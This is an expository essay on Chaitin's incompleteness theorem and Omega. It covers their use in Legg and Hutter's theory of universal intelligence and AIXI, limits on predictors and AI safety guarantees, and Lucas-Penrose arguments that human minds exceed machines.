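# Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness results in arguments about AI limits and idealized agents

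## What Chaitin proved about programs, proofs and the number Omega

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who worked for many years at IBM Research, proved limits on what any computer program or system of axioms can establish about the complexity of strings of digits. An AI system is a program, so these limits apply to it. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg built a theory of ideal agents on the same measure of complexity. Critics of machine intelligence argue that human minds escape the limits. Whether either use is sound depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

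### Programs, formal systems and complexity

In this theory, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a fixed general-purpose computer can run, with any input included in the string. Some programs print an answer and stop, and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any given program, which will happen. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself halt, then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

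A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, treats such a system as a program that goes through all possible texts, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints the theorem whenever it is. The system therefore has a size in bits, roughly proportional to the number of pages a textbook needs to set it out. A system is sound if all its theorems are true. If a sound system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it does not, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing theorems until the relevant one appeared, which is impossible. So no sound system can prove every truth about which programs halt, which is one version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

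The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. (Chaitin writes H(x) and calls it program-size complexity.) A string of a million 1s has a very small K, since a short loop prints it, and so do the first million binary digits of π. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows that fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language shifts K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another if a fixed-length interpreter is added to it.

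Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Chaitin reached this measure independently, in work that Grünwald and Vitányi date to 1960–64, 1965 and 1966 respectively. Chaitin also shares credit for discovering that K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every string. The incompleteness theorem and the number Omega are Chaitin's own.

A computer can approximate K(x) from above by running all the short programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one so far that prints x. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. One short program is therefore enough to show that a string is simple, while showing that it is complex requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that never stop.

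### The incompleteness theorem

Chaitin proved that every sound formal system has a bound L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

The proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the first number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words" names that number in far fewer. The proof replaces the phrase with a program that contains a complete copy of the formal system. The program lists the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than L", then prints that x and halts.

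For example, suppose the system takes up 10,000 bits, the search code takes up 1,000, and L is 20,000. Written in binary, 20,000 has 15 digits, and it needs about 30 bits if the program must also mark where the number ends. The whole program is then about 11,030 bits long. If the system proved that some string has complexity greater than 20,000, the search would find the first such theorem and print the string it refers to, so that string would have a program of about 11,030 bits. But because the system is sound, the string would have no program of 20,000 bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof and the search runs forever.

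The same contradiction arises for every L from 11,030 up, not just 20,000, because a larger L adds only a few bits to the program. In general, an N-bit system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than N + c, where c covers the search code and does not depend on the system. The program does not need to store L separately, because it can measure its own copy of the system and work out L from that. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, a 1994 summary that dates the theorem to 1970, Chaitin reports writing the code in four purpose-built versions of the programming language LISP, with c between 735 and 2,359 bits.

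Coin tosses can easily produce a string whose high complexity the 10,000-bit system cannot prove. Fewer than 2^20,001 programs have 20,000 bits or fewer, while 20,100 tosses can produce any of 2^20,100 strings, so the chance that the resulting string x has complexity 20,000 or less is below 2^-99. K(x) is therefore almost certainly greater than 20,000, but the system can never prove it. The same holds for the axioms that mathematicians actually use. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives 100,000 bits as a rough ceiling on L for formal arithmetic or set theory under most natural choices of language, so a million tosses are enough.

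According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), an algorithm can calculate a suitable L from the system, but no algorithm can take an arbitrary system and return a particular x whose complexity exceeds that L. Random coin tosses produce such an x with near certainty, but without a proof that its complexity exceeds L.

### Omega

Omega packs the halting problem into a single number. The definition needs one convention, that no valid program is the opening stretch of a longer valid program, so that a computer reading bits one at a time knows when the program has ended. Write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

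Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

The term 2^(−|p|) is the chance that |p| coin tosses produce p, so Omega is the probability that a computer halts when a coin supplies each bit of its program. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, objects that Omega is not the probability of halting for a program drawn at random from the list of all programs. That is right, but the coin-toss interpretation is still correct because it concerns endless sequences of tosses, and some such sequences may never complete a valid program.

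A toy machine, too simple to be universal, shows how the digits of Omega carry information about halting. Its only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Suppose that 110 loops and the other three halt. Omega is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.875, which is 0.111 in binary. Somebody who knows only these three binary digits can find out which program loops. They can run all four in parallel and, each time one halts, add its term to a running total. After 0, 10 and 111 have halted, the total is 0.875. If 110 halted too, the total would rise to 1, but Omega is below 1, so 110 never halts.

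On a universal machine the procedure is the same. Given the first n bits of Omega, one can run all programs in parallel until the total reaches the number those bits represent. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will then run forever, because halting would add at least 2^-n and carry the total past Omega. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test the even numbers in turn and stop at the first failure, so it halts exactly if the conjecture is false. A few thousand bits of Omega would in principle settle this and a vast number of similar questions, but they would settle almost nothing in practice, because the time needed to extract the answers from n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. Chaitin calls Omega the ideal axiom but adds that it is "in fact useless".

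The digits are also incompressible. A fixed piece of code can use the first n bits to work out every string of complexity n or less, then print a string that is not among them. That string has complexity above n, so no program much shorter than n bits can produce those first n bits. This limits what can be proved. Suppose an N-bit system proves k digits of Omega, scattered among the first n. A program could contain the system, read those k digits off its theorems, and include the other n − k digits verbatim, for a total of N + (n − k) bits plus a constant. This total cannot fall much below n, so an N-bit system can determine at most N + c bits of Omega, where c is another constant. Chaitin dates this result to 1986, and c ranges from 2,933 to 7,581 bits in his four versions of LISP. *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* (2016) notes that Muchnik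 also discovered the weaker result that a system can determine only finitely many digits.

Some bits of Omega can still be computed. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined the first 64 for one particular machine, modelled on a design of Chaitin's. They ran the candidate programs of up to 84 bits for 100 instructions each and proved that those still running would never stop, which left about 3.2 million that halt. Longer programs also add to Omega, so settling which programs of up to 84 bits halt did not determine its first 84 bits. They showed that the longer programs add less than 2^-68, but a carry from that addition could change the last four of the first 68 bits, so only 64 were certain. The method does not scale, because each extension requires new proofs that long-running programs never halt.

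At the other extreme, Robert Solovay constructed a machine for which ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle even one digit of Omega. Calude and colleagues point out that the same number can be the Omega of both a Solovay machine and a machine for which ZFC can settle some digits. How many digits a system can prove therefore depends partly on how the number is described.

### Ten pounds of axioms

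Chaitin wrote in 1982 that he would like to be able to say that nobody can derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms". If weight means complexity, this is false. Let n be the number whose binary digits are the 20,100 coin tosses from before. The 10,000-bit system proves "n = n" in one line, and that theorem is about as complex as n itself, since anyone can read n off it. But the system cannot prove that n is complex. Chaitin's remark does not distinguish the complexity of a theorem as a string of symbols from the complexity that a theorem attributes to something else.

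Chaitin saw the problem, and by 1992, in a passage that Salehi quotes, he had reformulated the principle to say that axioms of complexity N cannot yield a theorem asserting that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. Nobody disputes this version, but it only repeats his incompleteness theorem. It does not explain why other sentences are unprovable, which the metaphor of weight had seemed to explain.

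Another criticism targets the usual reading of the bound L, on which it reflects a system's power and axioms with more information can certify higher complexity. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that L merely reflects how one happens to number the possible programs. Raatikainen takes K(x) to be the smallest code number of any program that prints x, and shows that for every formal system some legitimate numbering makes L zero. The numbering assigns 0 to a program that searches the system's theorems for a statement "K(x) is greater than 0" and prints the x it finds. If the search succeeded, the program would print a string of complexity 0 that the system had proved to have complexity greater than 0. So the search never succeeds, the system proves no such statement, and L is zero. If the numbering is chosen this way for ZFC, theories of very different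 strength share the same bound, because every weaker theory, down to elementary arithmetic, proves only statements that ZFC also proves.

Raatikainen admits that the numbering is contrived, and one might reply that sensible languages, such as Chaitin's LISPs, give sensible constants. But I don't need the contrived numbering to see the main point.

N + c is only an upper bound. Adding thousands of bits of redundant axioms, such as "n = n" for random values of n, raises N without making the system any stronger. Raatikainen also cites an argument by the logician Michiel van Lambalgen that infinitely many theories of different strength, all between ordinary arithmetic and set theory, have the same L. When a correspondent on a foundations of mathematics mailing list replied that complexity at least sets an upper bound on strength, Raatikainen allowed that something like this might hold, but maintained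 that "there is simply no correlation between complexity and strength". Judging by these examples, he seems to be right. The theorem guarantees that a bound exists but gives no way to rank systems by their bounds.

In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the metaphor by defining a sentence's weight as its complexity minus its length. The sentence "n = n" is complex only when it is long, so its weight stays small however random n is. They prove that every sound, finitely specified theory strong enough for arithmetic has a number N greater than the weight of any of its theorems. They concede that N depends on how sentences are encoded, and that it makes no sense to measure a theory's power by N.

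Salehi argues that the repair still fails. If a sentence S lies well above the bound, so does the sentence "if a contradiction holds, then S", which is only a few symbols longer and about equally complex. This second sentence should therefore be unprovable, but it is a tautology, so every theory proves it. The repair avoids this problem only if no sentence lies that far above the bound, which the proof by Calude and Jürgensen rather suggests. Their proof relies on theorems obeying the grammar of the formal language, but unprovable sentences obey it too, so the bound would hold for all sentences and could not explain why some of them lack proofs.

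Other scales are little better, at least if they measure weight in whole bits. On any scale of the kind Chaitin wanted, a contradiction must be the heaviest because it proves everything, and a tautology must be the lightest because everything proves it. Salehi observes that a whole-number scale has only finitely many values between those two weights. There is an infinite sequence of increasingly strong theories of arithmetic, so infinitely many of them would have to weigh the same.

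## How Hutter and Legg use uncomputability in the theory of ideal agents

In the 1982 paper, Chaitin listed formal definitions of intelligence among the tasks for future research. Legg and Hutter (2007) published such a definition, based on Kolmogorov complexity, in *Universal Intelligence*, and wrote that the idea of testing intelligence this way was "perhaps first suggested by Chaitin". The definition uses only the complexity measure from Chaitin's work. Incompleteness becomes relevant when one asks what a computer could do with the definition, or what anyone could prove about programs designed to meet it.

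### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter treat an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Whatever it interacts with is its environment. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

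V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. The set E contains every environment that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, including random environments with computable probabilities. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

This weighting is a form of Occam's razor. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which gives 10 next, but it also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10 because its rule is simpler, and the formula likewise gives higher scores to agents that favour simpler rules. By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

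AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Υ is an agent's expected reward when its environment is drawn at random with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). AIXI starts from those probabilities, updates them with each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. But Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI, so the top score is not independent evidence that AIXI deserves to be called intelligent. A theorem they cite from Hutter's earlier work is better evidence. It shows that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

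Neither Υ nor AIXI is computable, because the weights depend on K. A computer can approximate K(μ) only from above, so it can approximate the weight only from below. Chaitin's theorem implies that a sound formal system cannot prove that any particular environment has a weight less than 2^(−L).

Legg and Hutter reply that a good definition does not need to come with a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. If they had defined randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, someone could have built a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about uncomputability, but the analogy is imperfect because Υ depends on the choice of programming language, while the randomness of an infinite sequence does not. Changing the language can shift K by a constant,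 and a shift of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter concede that this can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the language is simple, but they know of no elegant way to choose one language.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) avoids choosing a reference language by modelling the agent as a computation inside a universal environment, which then serves as that language. This settles what complexity means within one world but gives no neutral way to average over all worlds, which Υ requires.

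### Computable substitutes

One way to get a usable test is to replace K with a computable measure. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test asks people or machines to complete letter sequences of graded complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a rating of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g, because two sequences alternate) has a rating of 12. The ratings use Kt, a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Including running time makes Kt computable. Once a computer has found a program with a total of 40, any program with a lower total must be shorter than 40 bits and finish within 2^40 steps, so a finite search can find the lowest total. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results with human subjects. Their main criticism is that it tests only prediction, since the subject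 never has to act.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, replaces AIXI with a computable version, AIXItl, which considers every program of up to l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will collect. Because a program could be chosen for an estimate that is too high, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it then takes the action proposed by the admitted program with the highest estimate.

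This takes on the order of t · 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, 2^l is about 10^301. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, growth by a factor of 10^301 would take about three centuries, if physics allowed it. Hutter expects the initial search for proofs to take far more computation than the cycles.

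Incompleteness affects which programs AIXItl admits. Hutter concedes that there may be efficient programs that never overrate themselves but that AIXItl ignores, because no proof of this exists or none is short enough to be found. So his claim that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on length and time covers only agents that can provably justify their ratings. This gap in the guarantee is a small problem compared with AIXItl's running time.

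Chaitin's theorem applies more directly to Choi's (2026) *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, which divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description. A system "knows" a domain if this ratio grows without limit as the domain does. A lookup table for multiplication needs more storage for every product, while a routine of about 800 bits multiplies numbers of any length. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to compress the other. Showing this for particular outputs requires a lower bound on their complexity, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of such bounds beyond L.

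Choi's "structural bypass" is to argue about typical inputs. He reasons that most long inputs are incompressible and a short fixed program cannot compress them, so most outputs must be complex too. The counting argument used for coin tosses does show that most long inputs are incompressible, and Chaitin's theorem does not prevent this conclusion because it restricts only claims about particular strings. But it does not follow that most outputs are complex, because a short program can discard information. For example, a short fixed program can answer 0 to every input. The argument works for multiplication because a product retains much of the information in its factors, but anyone applying it to other systems would have to show this separately for each one.

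### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Some uncomputable functions are harder to compute than others. K is one of the less difficult ones because it is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of it that eventually settle on the right value. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should also be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything harder and the ideal would then be useless as a guide to practical research. The predictions of Solomonoff induction are limit computable, but AIXI with an infinite future, as Hutter first defined it, is not.

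Leike and Hutter trace the failure to two sources. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, in which case better and better estimates might keep changing which one looks best. Either action would do, but detecting the tie is hard. Second, Hutter's formula for expected reward counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which no finite computation can confirm. They deal with the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and with the second by defining expected reward recursively, one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit-computable but still uncomputable, and for some reference machines it is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem.

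Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a limit-computable agent whose average performance approaches the optimum in every environment of the class. But limit computability offers only weak guidance, because a user can never tell how far the current guess is from the right action.

Uncomputability causes a different problem when AIXI shares a world with other AIXI agents. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate or approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, replace AIXI with an agent that predicts both its own actions and its observations as parts of one universe. These agents can model each other using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical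 device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would recreate the contradiction in Turing's proof.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents can make consistent predictions about one another. When two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But no program can implement a reflective oracle, so the new theory is as much an idealization as the old one. Genewein and colleagues still put "Universal AI" at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. Legg had earlier examined whether a computable program can come anywhere near it.

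### Legg's limits on predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a simple computable predictor could rival Solomonoff induction. A predictor here is a program that reads the first bits of an infinite sequence and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, and Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

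No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any given predictor, a short program can run it and print the opposite of each guess, much as in Turing's proof about halting. The predictor guesses every bit of the resulting sequence wrong, and the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more, since otherwise the sequence it guesses wrong would be one of them. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

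Some predictors can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and they need only slightly more than n bits. Legg's construction stores a number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To guess bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then picks one that matches the sequence so far and uses its next bit as the guess. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and one of them prints the sequence being predicted. h has much the same role here as the first n digits of Omega have in the halting problem. It exists, but no general method can calculate it.

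Legg then proved that for every sound formal system there is a number m such that, for n above m, the system cannot prove of any program that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The proof adapts Chaitin's. A search program lists the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", then prints p. The search program contains the system, the search code and the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But p has a complexity of about n, so no program that short can print it, and the search must run forever. The result also follows directly from Chaitin's theorem if the system can prove Legg's bound on complexity. Such a system could turn a proof that p learns these sequences into a proof that K(p) exceeds n minus a constant, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for large n.

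Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine, without showing a calculation. Shen's rough ceiling for Chaitin's own bound is 100,000 bits, which is a hundred times higher but still only about 12 kilobytes. Legg argues that because powerful predictors must be complex, the theory behind them will be very hard to work with, so the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This argument does not depend on the incompleteness theorem, which gives the stronger result that beyond m the mathematical analysis is impossible even in theory. Legg extends both conclusions to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to predict its rewards.

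Another result in the same paper makes the theorem look much less threatening. Lemma 6.2 describes a simple predictor. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those whose output disagrees with the bits so far, and predicts the next bit using the first remaining program in a fixed order. It learns every sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, prints the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. Legg notes that a faster-growing limit such as 2^(2^n) would work just as well.

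The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are therefore those that exceed every such limit again and again. For n = 300, 2^n is about 10^90, while the observable universe contains some 10^80 atoms. Nobody will ever have to predict the later bits of such a sequence, because nothing could compute them in time. Legg likewise calls these sequences "practically impossible to compute".

The simple predictor is no use in practice either, since its workload roughly quadruples with every bit. The difficulty in prediction is learning quickly with a tolerable amount of computation, and Legg's theorem does not address speed of learning or computation. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and admits that this makes the analysis much harder.

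The theorem also limits only what can be proved. A programmer could still find a predictor of the required kind by chance, though the chances are poor. Random coin tosses easily produce a complex string, but they would have to get h exactly right to complete Legg's construction. A finite trial could not confirm success, because the definition allows any number of early mistakes. But a useful predictor does not need to meet this definition, and experiments can measure how well it does on the data people care about. Machine learning became largely experimental, as Legg expected, but I doubt that either of his limits is the reason, because a simple predictor provably learns every sequence anyone is likely to meet.

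### Omega in the genes

In 2003, Hutter raised a different worry, that evolution "could have developed and coded something like Ω into our genes". He takes this possibility more seriously than the physicist Roger Penrose's argument against machine minds, which he thinks has loopholes. Hutter calls Ω the "number of wisdom" because its first n digits contain the answers to 2^n undecidable problems. If such information guides human reasoning, then a simple definition like AIXI lacks the important part, and nobody could derive an efficient AI from it, though engineers might copy the information from genes or brains.

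Taken literally, this is very unlikely. If evolution is a computable process with random mutations, it could get digits of Omega only by calculation or by luck. To calculate the first n digits, it would have to wait for the slowest halting program of up to n bits to finish, and that time grows faster than any computable function of n. The chance of guessing all n digits correctly is 2^(−n). Natural selection could improve on those odds if organisms with more correct digits had more offspring. But extracting answers from the digits takes just as long as calculating them, so correct digits beyond the first few would be useless to any organism.

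A looser and more plausible reading is that "something like Ω" means a compact store of results from billions of years of trial and error, each computable but requiring a great deal of computation to find again. Intelligence would then be computable, but very hard to derive from scratch. A machine can also inherit such results instead of repeating the search, as language models do when they learn from text people wrote. Genewein and colleagues list a blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among what AI runs have already produced. This does not answer Hutter's question of whether a short definition alone can lead to an efficient algorithm, but people who build AI do not have to start from such a definition.

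### From impossibility theorems to particular systems

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collect more than forty results and conjectures that might limit AI and sort them by mechanism. They place Chaitin's theorem under "deduction", alongside Gödel's and Turing's. They conclude that the deductive results rule out any 100% guarantee of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

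Many of the deductive results are about the worst case. Rice's theorem, for example, generalizes Turing's to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. This does not imply that any particular program's behaviour is unknowable, since a program that prints 1 and stops clearly halts.

Chaitin's and Legg's theorems are stricter, because above the bound they rule out a proof in every case. But they rule out only a narrow kind of proof. For example, nobody can prove that a particular neural network has no description shorter than L bits when L is above the bound, but it is hard to see why an argument for the network's safety would need such a proof.

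Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a result that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program would harm people. An operator could respond by running only programs that come with a checked proof of some defined safety property, as AIXItl admits only programs with proven ratings. If the formal system is sound, the operator will reject some safe programs because of incompleteness, but will never accept one that lacks the property. Whether anyone can find such proofs for large neural networks is a hard question that Chaitin's theorem does not settle.

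Brcic and Yampolskiy's second reason for denying perfect guarantees is that machines act in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. This seems to me the stronger reason, because a proof about a program covers the hardware and the people around it only by assumption. But guarantees about bridges and lifts have the same limit, and it doesn't depend on Chaitin's results. Probabilistic guarantees need assumptions as well. The survey also covers the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. An estimate of how often a system will fail therefore depends on which problems one expects it to face.

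## The argument that human minds escape the limits of machines

Chaitin's theorem limits every formal system, and so every program that proves mathematical statements. People face the same limit if mechanism, the view that some computer program could match a human mind's abilities, is true. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that mechanism is false, and Penrose defended versions of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. More recent writers have used Chaitin's results to argue against mechanism.

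### The argument from Gödel's theorem

For any sound formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly if F cannot prove it. If F did prove G, then G would be false, and a sound system proves nothing false. So F does not prove G, and G is true. The anti-mechanist argument builds on this:

1. Suppose that a sound formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that a certain person can establish.
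2. The person can see that F's Gödel sentence G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. So the person can establish something that F cannot prove, and F does not match the person after all.

The argument does not depend on which system F is, and any program that prints mathematical statements amounts to a formal system. So if the argument works, no program matches the person. Adding G to F as a new axiom does not avoid the problem, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

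The argument is about an idealized person. A finite table could list everything an actual human will ever say, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas replies that the question is what a mind could do, not what it actually does.

*The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003) presents the argument as a dialogue. A mechanist offers a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas asks whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and will also prove that 0 = 1, so it cannot be a model of a mind. If it cannot, it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Lucas then knows that its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas claims only that he can refute each proposed machine in turn, and he allows that people might one day make something of silicon with a mind of its own.

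Lucas relies on the mechanist to say whether the machine will ever prove its Gödel sentence. That is the same question as whether the machine is consistent, and a mechanist may not know the answer. Lucas replies that mechanists have to support their case, and that it must in principle be possible to know which machine a person is supposed to be. But mechanism is only the claim that some program matches the person, which could be true even if nobody can identify the program or confirm that it is consistent.

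A mechanist could also build a machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically, in stages. To continue past all the finite stages, the machine needs names for the transfinite ordinals that number the later ones, and no program can supply all of these names. Lucas is confident that people could always invent the next name. This assumes that people can do something no program can, which is what the argument was meant to show.

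### Knowing that a system is sound

Gödel drew the more careful conclusion that if a person can know that a formal system F is sound, then F does not capture everything the person can know. Koellner (2018) restates this formally in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. To conclude that no formal system captures everything a person can know, one must also assume that people can recognize the soundness of whichever system matches them.

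The ability to tell whether any given system is consistent is a great deal to assume. If we add to ordinary arithmetic the axiom that a certain program never halts, the new system is consistent if and only if the program never halts, because arithmetic can prove that a program halts by tracing its run. Anyone who could tell whether every system is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. An argument that starts by granting people this ability has already assumed that they surpass every program. Koellner's own example was arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved in 2018. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, but Koellner called the example "merely representative", and the general point still holds.

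Koellner also asks whether a better argument could succeed from the same starting point, and makes the assumptions as generous as possible. The idealized mind knows every truth of logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, never errs, and knows that it knows what it knows. William Reinhardt proved that these assumptions are consistent with a machine producing the same mathematical output as the mind. Timothy Carlson proved that they are even consistent with the mind knowing that it is some machine. They rule out only that the mind knows which machine it is, so they cannot refute mechanism on their own. They do imply a disjunction that Gödel stated in 1951, that either no machine matches the idealized mind or there are mathematical truths that the mind can never prove. Gödel believed the first but did not claim to have proved it.

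Lucas's best reply is that people sometimes establish consistency. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that arithmetic does not contain. But the system in premise 1 contains, by definition, every principle the person could ever use, so the person has no outside principle to appeal to. Confidence in consistency is also weakest for the strongest systems. Gottlob Frege's axioms for sets looked sound until Russell derived a contradiction from them. In *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, Feferman adds that even the intended meaning of modern set theory is highly problematic. His criticism is telling because he finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view.

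People also make mistakes, so a system that matches them would be unsound. Lucas answers that people correct their contradictions, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a program can also withdraw statements. The statements it never withdraws may form a set that no program can list, in which case Gödel's theorem in its usual form does not apply. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the theorem to this case and again arrives at a disjunction.

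Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which does not require inspecting F. A person reasons, "Everything I can establish is true. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F together with the statement that I am F." Supposing that they are F, the person can see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system contains that supposition and all of the person's reasoning, so it should also be able to prove the sentence, which it cannot do. Penrose concludes that the person is not F.

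The weak point is the first step, the assumption that people know that everything they can establish is true. This assumption leads to a contradiction even without any claim about machines. The contradiction arises from the sentence "this person can never establish this sentence". If the person established it, it would be false, so somebody who knows that they establish only truths can conclude that they can never establish it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so they have established it. The philosopher David Chalmers raised this objection in 1995, and Koellner notes that formal theories of what a mind can prove run into similar inconsistencies under fairly general conditions. Penrose's contradiction may therefore come from the first assumption rather than from mechanism.

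Humans have blind spots too, as a similar sentence from Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) shows: "Penrose will never affirm this statement". Penrose cannot affirm it without contradiction, but anyone else, or a computer program, easily can.

### Chaitin's results in place of Gödel's

In a 2021 interview with Chaitin, the engineer Robert J. Marks said that Penrose uses Chaitin's work, along with Turing's and Gödel's, to argue that creativity is not computable and that AI will therefore never achieve it. The interview appears in *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable*, on the website Mind Matters. Marks directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the website and advocates what it calls "human exceptionalism". The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design.

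Penrose's argument rests on Gödel's and Turing's results, and Marks does not explain what Chaitin's would add. The obvious candidate is the argument that people can grasp Omega although no program can calculate it, so human understanding must go beyond computation.

This argument confuses defining a number with calculating it. People can define Omega, show that it lies between 0 and 1, and prove that its digits are incompressible. A program can do all of this too, since the definition takes one line and the proofs are ordinary mathematics that a computer can check. Neither people nor programs can calculate all the digits. Calude and colleagues needed a computer as well as human proofs to determine 64 of them. The same Mind Matters page includes the line "only an infinite mind could calculate each bit", which would put the task beyond humans as well as computers.

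Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2025) give a more explicit version of the argument in *Application of Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity*. They take a formal system for quantum gravity whose Chaitin bound is c, and define a string s* of at most c + 1 bits whose complexity, K(s*), is greater than its length. They argue that the system cannot prove that K(s*) is greater than c, but that a "non-algorithmic understanding" can deduce it.

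Their definition describes s* without giving its digits, and a formal system can also prove the claim about a string described this way. Fewer than 2^(c+1) programs have c bits or fewer, but 2^(c+1) strings have exactly c + 1 bits, so at least one of these strings has a complexity above c. Let s* be the first such string in numerical order. Then K(s*) is greater than c, and the proof needs only ordinary arithmetic. Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof for a string whose digits are written out, and Faizal and his co-authors do not show that any mind can give such a proof. They posit a function that no program can compute and that returns "true" for such statements.

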